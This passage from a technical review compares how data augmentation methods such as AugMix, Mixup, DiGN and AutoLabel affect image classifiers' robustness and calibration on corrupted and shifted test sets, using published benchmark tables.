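where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a network's accuracy on the original test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new one. The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new set that one would expect from an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy. They found it by fitting a straight line to the results of 78 standard networks, after rescaling each accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$. On ImageNetV2, the line fitted almost perfectly. Suppose that standard networks with 77% clean accuracy typically reach 65% on the new photographs. An augmented network that scores 77% and 66% then has an effective robustness of one point.

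A network can have positive effective robustness and still classify fewer of the new photographs correctly than the standard network. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on motion blur had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, but its clean accuracy was only 67.5%, compared with about 76% for the standard network. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask whether a method raises $\mathrm{acc}_2$ itself.

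Among networks with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness on corruptions poorly predicted effective robustness on new photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2, 0.06 for ObjectNet and 0.02 for ImageNet-A, but 0.50 to 0.65 for the four video tests. The researchers' summary that the two kinds of robustness are "at most weakly correlated" is therefore too broad. Robustness to defocus blur was one of the better predictors of robustness on single video frames (0.66 in one collection), perhaps because video frames are often slightly blurred.

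Training on a corruption may not improve results on a test set, even when robustness to that corruption predicts performance there. Networks that handled brightness changes well also tended to do well on ImageNetV2, yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on that test set. More training data was the only approach that helped on several of the test sets, but it didn't always help. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images lost 0.2.

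### Paintings, blurry photographs and storefronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues collected test sets that each vary something more specific. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, such as paintings and toys, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, so these styles should be largely new to a network trained on ImageNet. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 Flickr photographs found by searching for a class name and the word "blurry".

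The task in StreetView StoreFronts is to identify the type of business in a picture of a shop. The networks train on pictures taken in North America in 2019, and the test pictures differ in year, camera or country. The table gives errors for ResNet-50, with the four ImageNet-C blurs alongside the real blurs.

| Error (%) | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Storefronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
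| Standard | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 | – |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 | – |

Every augmentation that lowers the error on simulated blur also lowers it on real blur, and the methods rank in nearly the same order, but the gains on real blur are much smaller. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduce the error by 20 points on simulated blur and 7 on real blur, and AugMix alone reduces it by 11 and 4.3. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million labelled pictures, reduces the error by 6 points on simulated blur and 3.9 on real blur, so a larger share of its gain remains. With only 1,000 photographs, small differences mean little,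 such as the one between AugMix and DeepAugment, whose results differ by two photographs.

Part of the shrinkage may come from how ImageNet-C simulates defocus. It blurs the whole picture equally, whereas a real lens blurs objects according to their distance. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) describes a way to imitate this, which was used to make the ImageNet-3DCC test set. A separate network, MiDaS, estimates the depth of each part of an ImageNet photograph, and software then blurs the near or far parts or adds fog that depends on depth. The paper also proposes training on such pictures, since they resemble real conditions more closely than corruptions that ignore depth.

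Every network's error roughly doubles on photographs of French storefronts. AugMix lowers it by only 1.3 points, and style transfer and DeepAugment raise it. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested clothing photographs that differed from the training set in garment size, viewpoint, zoom or visibility. AugMix raised the score (mean average precision) on these photographs from 55.1 to 57.3, but it raised the score on ordinary test photographs slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4. The correction for clean accuracy is meant to keep such general improvements from being counted as robustness.

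### Why the two groups disagreed

Hendrycks and colleagues called their findings on ImageNet-R and real blur "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their own collection, and their measurements largely agree with the originals. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, so better clean accuracy cannot explain its gain. The same combination showed no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

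The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the choice of test photographs. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary pictures collected in much the same way as ImageNet's. They are harder for networks, but they are not degraded, so there is little reason to expect training on distorted images to help. ImageNet-R's images differ from ImageNet's in texture and colour, which augmentation also changes.

The correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNet-R also depends on which networks are included. It was 0.35 across all the non-standard networks, but 0.76 among those with robustness methods other than adversarial training, a group that includes the augmentation methods. The second figure is more relevant to choosing between augmentation methods, because adversarially trained networks behave quite differently from augmented ones.

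Neither general claim is correct. Gains on ImageNet-C carry over to real changes in texture and sharpness, but not to recognising French shops. Of these test sets, only the blurry photographs allow a direct comparison between a computer-made corruption and its real counterpart.

### Snow and rain on traffic signs

Instead of hoping that general transformations will cover bad weather, a researcher can train a network to imitate it. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared this approach with AugMix on small pictures of traffic signs. They used a variation model $G$, a network that takes a clean sign $x$ and a set of numbers $z$ describing the weather, and returns the same sign in that weather. Training then aims for

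$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in\mathcal Z}\;\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(G(x,z)),y\big)\Big],$$

which means low loss under the most harmful weather within the allowed range $\mathcal Z$. The researchers approximated the inner maximum in three ways. Random weather uses a single random $z$ for each picture. "Worst of ten" draws ten and keeps the one with the highest loss. Adversarial weather takes ten steps that change $z$ to raise the loss. They trained each version on weather of severity 2 or severity 5, and averaged the results over five runs.

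| Accuracy at severity 5 (%) | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs only | under 70 | 57.9 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 |
| Random weather, trained at severity 5 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst of ten, trained at severity 5 | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Adversarial weather, trained at severity 5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |
| Random weather, trained at severity 2 | – | 66.1 |
| Adversarial weather, trained at severity 2 | – | 70.2 |

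Training on learned weather also improved calibration. At severity 5, the expected calibration error (ECE) was above 30% for the network trained on clean signs and about 20% to 22% for those trained on learned weather of that severity. With AugMix, the ECE was 32% on snow and 54.6% on rain, so the network was usually wrong but still confident under heavy rain.

The gain in accuracy on rain depends heavily on the severity of the training weather. Training on random weather of severity 5 beats training on clean signs by only 1.3 points, while training on the milder weather beats it by 8.2. Very heavy rain may hide so much of a sign that the network has little to learn from. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude in general that severe training weather is best for severe test weather, but their results on rain contradict this.

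Random weather also needs the least computation of the three versions, because it calls the variation model once per picture, whereas adversarial weather takes ten steps. In three of the four comparisons, random weather was not significantly worse than adversarial weather. In the fourth, accuracy on rain, adversarial weather led by a significant 4.1 points (p = 0.016), although the researchers report no statistically significant loss from using random weather. Training with random weather still took longer than ordinary adversarial training with ten steps per image, probably because the variation model was larger than the tiny classifier.

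AugMix's poor result is weak evidence about larger networks, because the classifier had only four layers. The researchers also replaced AugMix's consistency loss with ordinary classification loss on the altered signs. The comparison favored the variation model, which had learned the weather used in the test, while AugMix had not. In the same group's earlier work on brightness and contrast, AugMix matched or beat the learned methods on accuracy.

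The weather in the sign images is also artificial. The signs come from *CURE-TSR* (2017), a dataset of about 2.2 million sign images, some from Belgian streets and some from a game engine. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) explains that the researchers added conditions such as rain and snow to existing Belgian footage. A variation model trained on these images has to imitate a software effect, which is presumably easier than imitating real weather.

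### LAION-C and the problem of familiar corruptions

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar corruptions because ImageNet's training photographs are mostly clean. Many current models instead train on LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, or on similar collections. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this training data already includes blur, noise and compression. If so, a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect training on those corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones.

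A search of LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up matching pictures. The search doesn't show how common such pictures are, but even rare examples may be enough to improve robustness, as Mintun and colleagues found with impulse noise.

Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial corruptions, each at five severities, that the web is unlikely to contain. They applied these to ImageNet validation photographs grouped into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test. The table gives accuracies averaged over the severities. The middle column shows the highest score among the 18 models in their main results. Guessing would score about 6%.

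| Corruption | Best human (%) | Best model (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines: redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Glitched: shifts strips sideways and the colour channels apart | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard: lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |
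| Geometric shapes: covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers: pastes on 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |

Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers under laboratory conditions. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. Their average accuracy was 47.0%. The best human scores average 55.2%, but they come from several students, because each student saw only two of the six corruptions.

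Two large vision transformers, EVA-G (2023) and EVA-02-L (2024), scored highest overall, at 67.5% and 66.8%. A ViT-H trained on LAION's pictures and captions scored 57.3%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 that accept both images and text, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with a modern recipe, scored 19.9%. All of these models are at least two years old, so current ones may score higher.

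The models outperform people most clearly when something covers the object. On average, the stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest severity and 92% at the highest, so a model that still answers correctly is probably using the background. Models and people also tend to fail on different pictures.

Li and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence that the corruptions in LAION-C are less familiar than those in ImageNet-C. Models score lower on LAION-C, even when both datasets use the same 16 classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares feature statistics, is also larger between LAION and LAION-C (about 70) than between LAION and ImageNet-C (about 40). But both measures depend on how much a corruption damages the image as well as how unfamiliar it is. Hiding most of an object would lower accuracy, and probably raise the FID, even if pictures covered in stickers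 were common on the web.

Most of the augmentation results on ImageNet-C come from networks trained only on ImageNet, so the argument does not undermine them. But it makes comparisons between those networks and web-trained ones unreliable. The two benchmarks also rank models differently. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.66.

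### Augmentation after large-scale pretraining

If web pictures already contain many corruptions, pretraining on them might make augmentation unnecessary. Hendrycks and colleagues compared two versions of ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network. One was trained on ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix, and the other had first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures labelled by hashtag.

| ResNeXt-101 | Clean error (%) | mCE | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
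|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.7 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 10.2 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 11.5 |
| With Instagram pretraining | 17.8 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 45.4 |

Augmentation improves results on corruptions more than pretraining does, except on fog and brightness, where pretraining does better. Pretraining does much better on the two sets of real pictures. Its result on ImageNet-R is hard to interpret because Instagram contains plenty of drawings and cartoons, so these styles may not have been new to the network. The researchers did not combine the two approaches, so we don't know whether their gains would add up.

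The evidence is better for smaller-scale pretraining, since the combined method of Siedel and colleagues also made an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer more robust. But ImageNet is much smaller and cleaner than a web collection.

Training a web-pretrained model on a specific corruption can still greatly improve its accuracy on that corruption. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on ImageNet training pictures with the LAION-C corruptions added, mainly to check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, while clean accuracy on the 16 classes fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The training and test corruptions were identical, so these results don't show whether accuracy would improve on unfamiliar ones. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same web-trained model with and without a broad method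 such as AugMix, then compare the two versions on corruptions unlike those in either training set.

Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, studied how best to use distorted pictures once a model is pretrained. They started from a ViT-B/16 that had learned from ImageNet without labels, by a method called DINO. The obvious approach is to fine-tune it on distorted pictures with their labels. They added a stage before this, called distillation, with two copies of the network. A frozen teacher receives the clean picture, and a student receives the distorted one and learns to reproduce the teacher's features:

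$$\mathcal L=\|h_S-h_T\|^2+\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\|h_S^p-h_T^p\|^2+50\,\mathcal L_{\text{attn}}.$$

Here $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the teacher's and student's features for the whole image. The transformer divides the image into $P$ patches, and $h_T^p$ and $h_S^p$ are the features for patch $p$. The last term compares how strongly the two networks rely on each patch. Both versions were then trained on labeled, distorted images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

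| Accuracy on distorted pictures (%) | Fine-tuning only | Distillation, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels missing | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| 90% of pixels missing | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 5 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 9 | 80.1 | 83.9 |

Distillation raises accuracy by 1.3 to 3.9 points. Most of the gain comes from matching the whole-picture features, since that term alone gives 81.2%, 84.1% and 83.6% on the three strongest distortions. The gain can be much larger on other datasets, such as STL-10, which has only 5,000 training pictures. There, accuracy with 90% of the pixels missing rose from 69.5% to 91.0%.

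Alexis and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clean teacher, but the distilled network also had 25 extra passes through the images. A second control, with the same extra training and no teacher, would separate the two effects. Alexis and colleagues also trained a separate network for each type of distortion and tested it only on that type. The method therefore suits a camera with a known fault better than one that may be used in any weather.

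## How augmentation changes calibration on corrupted images

Corruption lowers a network's accuracy faster than its confidence, so calibration gets worse as the images degrade. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues documented this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Hendrycks and colleagues note in the AugMix paper that even networks designed to quantify uncertainty performed poorly under such corruption.

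Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on clean images and on images with three kinds of noise. Accuracy fell from 94.3% on clean images to 60.3% on noisy ones, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 3.3% to 29.3%. Nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, so average confidence must have been close to accuracy plus ECE, or about 98% on clean images and 90% on noisy ones. Confidence therefore fell by only about eight points, while accuracy fell by 34.

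### Higher accuracy or lower confidence

Augmentation can narrow this gap by raising the network's accuracy without changing its confidence, or by lowering its confidence on every image. In the invented example below, each network gives the same confidence to every image in a set, so the ECE is the gap between that confidence and the network's accuracy on the set.

| Invented network (%) | Clean: accuracy, confidence | Clean gap | Corrupted: accuracy, confidence | Corrupted gap |
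|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95, 97 | 2 | 70, 90 | 20 |
| More accurate under corruption | 95, 97 | 2 | 85, 90 | 5 |
| Less confident everywhere | 95, 82 | 13 | 70, 75 | 5 |

Both changes cut the gap on corrupted images from 20 points to 5. Lower confidence improves calibration on those images because the standard network was far too confident, but worsens it on clean images, where the standard network's confidence was about right. Lowering confidence also leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. If every confidence drops by the same amount, a user who sets aside the least confident answers still sets aside the same ones.

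Mixup lowers confidence through its soft labels. The usual classification loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the label, so for a blend labelled 70% frog and 30% truck, it penalises a prediction of 100% frog. If the mixing weight is uniformly random, the larger share of a two-class label averages 75%. Test images are not blends, but the network is probably less confident on them too, because few of its training images were close to unmixed.

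### Calibration of four networks on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues measured the RMS calibration error of four networks. Each cell in the table gives the error on clean CIFAR-10 images first, then the error on CIFAR-10-C.

| RMS calibration error (%) | AllConvNet | DenseNet | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 5.4 → 21.2 | 7.5 → 26.7 | 6.8 → 27.6 | 3.0 → 16.4 | 5.7 → 23.0 |
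| Cutout | 4.0 → 21.3 | 6.4 → 27.8 | 3.8 → 19.6 | 4.4 → 21.4 | 4.7 → 22.5 |
| Mixup | 12.6 → 9.7 | 15.6 → 12.9 | 14.0 → 11.1 | 13.5 → 11.7 | 13.9 → 11.4 |
| CutMix | 3.1 → 15.4 | 5.4 → 25.6 | 5.0 → 17.8 | 3.5 → 19.6 | 4.2 → 19.6 |
| AutoAugment, reduced | 4.2 → 16.2 | 6.0 → 21.1 | 4.7 → 17.1 | 3.3 → 15.1 | 4.6 → 17.4 |
| Adversarial training | 11.1 → 10.4 | 16.2 → 15.0 | 10.7 → 10.6 | 5.8 → 11.6 | 11.0 → 11.9 |
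| AugMix | 2.2 → 5.2 | 5.0 → 11.7 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 3.0 → 8.3 | 3.6 → 8.5 |

Mixup halves the mean calibration error on corrupted images but more than doubles it on clean ones. All four Mixup networks are better calibrated on corrupted images than on clean ones, like the less confident network in the invented example. Ranked by calibration error, Mixup comes last on clean images but second, behind AugMix, on CIFAR-10-C.

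Comparing these figures with the error rates suggests how each method improves calibration. AugMix lowers the mean error on CIFAR-10-C by 16.5 points and the calibration error by 14.5, so higher accuracy could account for most of its calibration gain. Adversarial training lowers the mean error by only 1.8 points but the calibration error by 11.1, which is hard to explain without lower confidence. Mixup falls in between, lowering the mean error by 5.5 points and the calibration error by 11.6. The comparison is rough because RMS calibration error gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

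CutMix also uses soft labels, yet it improves calibration on clean images. A pasted patch has visible edges, so the network may learn to lower its confidence only when an image contains such a patch. A Mixup blend with a faint second image looks much more like an ordinary photograph.

The effect of the weaker methods depends heavily on the network. Cutout lowers the calibration error on corrupted images by 8.0 points with the Wide ResNet but raises it by 5.0 with the ResNeXt, and CutMix also lowers it with the first and raises it with the second. AugMix has the lowest calibration error on corrupted images with every network, ranging from 5.2% to 11.7%.

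If AugMix's calibration depends on its accuracy, calibration should be poor where AugMix makes the network less accurate. This happened in the 2026 traffic-sign experiments, where AugMix made a tiny network less accurate in heavy rain and left it badly calibrated.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tracked calibration on ImageNet-C as corruption severity increased. AugMix gave much better calibrated predictions than standard augmentation. With ensembles and AugMix, RMS calibration error stayed roughly constant even as classification error rose.

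### Consistency under Gaussian noise

The ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis therefore also report an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\mathrm{OE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\max\{\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m),\,0\}.$$

If this error is zero, no bin is overconfident, and the average confidence equals the accuracy minus the ECE. If it is nearly as large as the ECE, the average confidence is close to the accuracy plus the ECE. The confidences in the next table are estimated this way from the published figures for ResNet-18.

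| CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Estimated confidence | Accuracy on noise | ECE on noise | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3 | 3.3 | 98 | 60.3 | 29.3 | 90 |
| AugMix | 94.9 | 1.0 | 94 | 85.0 | 4.8 | 90 |
| AugMax | 94.1 | 8.7 | 85 | 82.3 | 3.2 | 79 |
| DiGN | 93.6 | 3.1 | 97 | 90.9 | 3.9 | 95 |
| TRADES | 83.8 | 16.7 | 67 | 77.8 | 14.8 | 63 |

On noisy images, the AugMix network is about as confident as the standard one, but it is right 85% of the time instead of 60%. This is the clearest evidence that AugMix improves calibration mainly by raising accuracy. AugMax is less accurate on noise than AugMix but has a lower ECE there because it is less confident. That lower confidence also makes its ECE on clean images worse. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the prediction, has confidence about 15 points too low on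 both clean and noisy images.

DiGN, the method that the paper introduces, adds Gaussian noise to training images and penalises any resulting change in the prediction. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\sigma\sim U[0,\sigma_{\max}]}\,\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta))\big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the prediction on the clean image, $p(x+\delta)$ is the prediction on the noisy copy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. As in AugMix, only the clean image enters the classification loss. On CIFAR, the noise strength $\sigma$ varies from zero to 0.2.

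The penalty works better than ordinary training on labelled noisy images. It gave an ECE on noise of 3.9% rather than 5.0% on CIFAR-10, and 7.8% rather than 10.8% on CIFAR-100. On clean CIFAR-100 images, it also gave a lower ECE (5.4% rather than 10.3%) and higher accuracy (72.8% rather than 67.8%).

In Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis's results, some baselines are better calibrated than DiGN on noisy images, although the paper describes DiGN's calibration gains as holding against all baselines. Adversarial training has a lower ECE than DiGN on both noisy CIFAR-10 and noisy CIFAR-100 images, as does AugMax on CIFAR-10 and TRADES on CIFAR-100. These methods are less accurate than DiGN on the noisy images, so DiGN may still be the better choice overall.

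They also tested DiGN on the other types of corruption, using a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18 with five times the usual width.

| RMS calibration error, all corruptions (%) | Standard | AugMix | DiGN | AugMix and DiGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 20.7 | 2.5 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 28.6 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 5.5 |
| Wide ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
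| Wide ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The combination improves on AugMix by 1.5 and 5.5 points with the Wide ResNet, and Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis give these two figures as the general range. With the DenseNet, the combination is no better than AugMix on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 points worse on CIFAR-100. On noise alone, the combination beats AugMix with both networks on both datasets.

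A more accurate network can be worse calibrated. On noisy CIFAR-100 images, the DenseNet is more accurate when trained with DiGN than with AugMix (66.0% against 55.4%), but its calibration error is also larger (14.1% against 7.8%). DiGN probably raised the network's confidence on noisy images by more than it raised accuracy.

### Labels that depend on the strength of the alteration

Mixup sets its soft labels by the mixing proportions, whether or not the network is overconfident. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces AutoLabel, which instead adjusts the labels according to measured calibration. AutoLabel groups augmented images by how far they are from the originals. For AugMix, it forms 15 groups based on the number of operations in the chain and the weight of the original image in the blend.

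After each pass through the training data, AutoLabel applies the same alterations to held-out images and measures the network's calibration on each group. It then changes the probability $\tilde y$ that the group's labels give to the correct class:

$$\tilde y_{t+1}=\tilde y_t-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{ECE}\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc}).$$

Here $\mathrm{conf}$ and $\mathrm{acc}$ are the average confidence and the accuracy on the held-out group, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The method keeps $\tilde y$ between the group's accuracy and 1 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

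Suppose the network is 90% confident and 80% accurate on one group, with an ECE of 10%. If $\alpha$ is 0.02, the label for the correct class drops by 0.002, from 1.000 to 0.998. It keeps dropping while the network is overconfident on that group, and rises again if the network becomes underconfident.

Qin and colleagues tested the method with a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "One random operation" means a single transformation of random strength per image. Ordinary label smoothing takes the same small amount of probability from the correct class for every image.

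| ECE (%), clean → corrupted | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One random operation | 4.1 → 13.0 | 2.0 → 6.4 |
| With label smoothing | 2.4 → 8.2 | 1.2 → 5.5 |
| With AutoLabel | 1.9 → 5.6 | 1.0 → 5.1 |
| AugMix | 4.5 → 10.9 | 1.5 → 4.9 |
| With label smoothing | 2.6 → 6.5 | 1.5 → 4.6 |
| With AutoLabel | 1.8 → 4.2 | 1.4 → 4.2 |

With AugMix on CIFAR-100, AutoLabel lowers the ECE on corrupted images by 6.7 points but raises accuracy on them by only 1.2 points, so most of the calibration gain must come from better-adjusted confidence. Unlike Mixup, AutoLabel also improves calibration on clean images. Ordinary label smoothing achieves about two thirds of the ECE reduction on CIFAR-100-C without needing groups or held-out measurements during training.

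Siedel and colleagues later found that adaptive soft labels helped little when training already used many kinds of transformation. But they judged the labels by accuracy, and the main benefit here is in calibration.

AutoLabel's benefit was larger at higher severities because plain AugMix's calibration worsened steadily with severity. In the AugMix paper, calibration error was nearly constant. Qin and colleagues used one chain of operations instead of three and labeled the blended images, which the original method does not do, so the two versions may behave differently.

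The gains may be smaller on ImageNet because the dataset is large. When Qin and colleagues trained on a random subset of it, calibration with ordinary labels became much worse, while AutoLabel kept the ECE low on clean images and limited its increase on corrupted ones.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 15.8% to 10.5% but raised it on clean images from 2.6% to 3.7%. Adding AutoLabel reduced the ECE to 6.5% on corrupted images and 2.0% on clean ones. Another method in the comparison, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, gives strongly attacked images almost uniform labels. It improved the ECE on corrupted images from 15.8% to 9.9% but lowered accuracy on them from 76.0% to 68.9%, which shows that a network can become better calibrated under corruption while making more mistakes.

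### How strongly to mix

Mixup's reputation for good calibration comes in large part from *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019). Qin and colleagues summarise its result as significantly better calibration on shifted images. The CIFAR-10-C results agree, but the large errors on clean images suggest that Mixup can also do harm.

The strength of mixing probably explains much of the difference. The parameter of Mixup's Beta distribution, $\alpha_{\text{mix}}$, controls this strength. At 1.0, every mixing weight is equally likely. At 0.2, most blends consist almost entirely of one image, and the larger share of the label averages about 90%.

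In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared several mixing strengths on a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. They also tested NoisyMix, which includes Mixup. The standard network in the table comes from a separate experiment with the same design.

| CIFAR-10 (%) | Clean ECE | ECE on corrupted images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
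|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.3 | 17.6 | 75.5 |
| Mixup, strength 0.2 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 77.0 |
| Mixup, strength 1.0 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 79.2 |
| NoisyMix, strength 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 91.5 |
| NoisyMix, strength 1.0 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 91.5 |

Weak Mixup is better calibrated than the standard network on both clean and corrupted images. Strong Mixup is more accurate on corrupted images but much worse calibrated on clean ones, where its ECE is 14.7%. Most of that error must be underconfidence. The network classifies 95.7% of clean images correctly and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 4.3 points.

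A network trained with strong NoisyMix is underconfident even on corrupted images. It makes about a third as many mistakes on them as the standard network but has a higher ECE. Soft labels lower its confidence, even though it is accurate enough to justify high confidence.

Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which strong mixing improves accuracy under corruption but worsens calibration. Their NoisyMix results on CIFAR-10 don't show this trade-off, since reducing the mixing strength from 1.0 to 0.2 cuts the ECE on corrupted images by four fifths without lowering accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same change reduces accuracy on corrupted images from 71.3% to 69.0% but improves their ECE from 21.7% to 4.1%.

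Their own remedy keeps the strong mixing and adds a penalty derived from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case among data distributions close to the observed one. They approximate this by penalising how quickly the loss changes when the pixels change:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_x\ell_i\|^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on mixed image $i$, $\nabla_x\ell_i$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and $\rho$ sets the weight of the penalty. The constant $q$ depends on how the method measures distance between distributions.

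In the main experiment, with strong mixing, the penalty lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 12.4% to 7.3% for Mixup and from 20.8% to 7.8% for NoisyMix. Accuracy on corrupted images changed little. The penalty also lowered the ECE of a Wide ResNet-28-2 on both datasets, though only from 13.1% to 12.6% for Mixup on CIFAR-100-C.

When mixing was weak, the penalty sometimes made calibration worse. With Mixup at a strength of 0.2, the penalty raised ECE from 10.1% to 11.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 8.5% to 10.7% on CIFAR-100-C. The penalty seems to counteract the underconfidence that strong mixing causes, which would explain why it helps less when mixing is weak.

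These results need repeating, because each comes from a single training run. Two of Hu and colleagues' experiments include the same configuration of NoisyMix with the penalty, but its ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 7.6% in one and 10.7% in the other. The weight of the penalty also had surprisingly little effect. For Mixup, the ECE on CIFAR-10-C stayed between 6.8% and 7.9% when $\rho$ was raised fifty-fold. Reducing the mixing strength is simpler than adding the penalty, and none of the published results covered here shows that strong mixing with the penalty is better overall.

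### Neighbourhood smoothing

Some recent methods change the training loss without altering the images. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, add a penalty for giving different predictions to similar training images. Partway through training, their method, NeSCal, finds the ten nearest neighbours of each image in the network's internal features. The loss then becomes

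$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,\mathrm{JS}(p_i\,\|\,p_j),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $W_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is a neighbour of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. AugMix's consistency loss also uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it compares copies of one image instead of different images.

Most of Horowitz and Gal's results, including the whole main comparison, are for clean test data. The next table gives their results on corrupted images. Focal loss is an older alternative that gives less weight to training images the network already classifies with high confidence.

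| Corrupted images (%) | Accuracy, usual loss → NeSCal | ECE, usual loss → NeSCal | ECE, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 71.7 → 72.4 | 15.9 → 16.0 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 73.9 → 74.6 | 17.4 → 16.1 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 47.6 → 49.3 | 21.4 → 18.6 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 47.5 → 49.3 | 25.5 → 19.0 | 16.1 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 24.7 → 25.5 | 22.2 → 17.2 | 13.9 |

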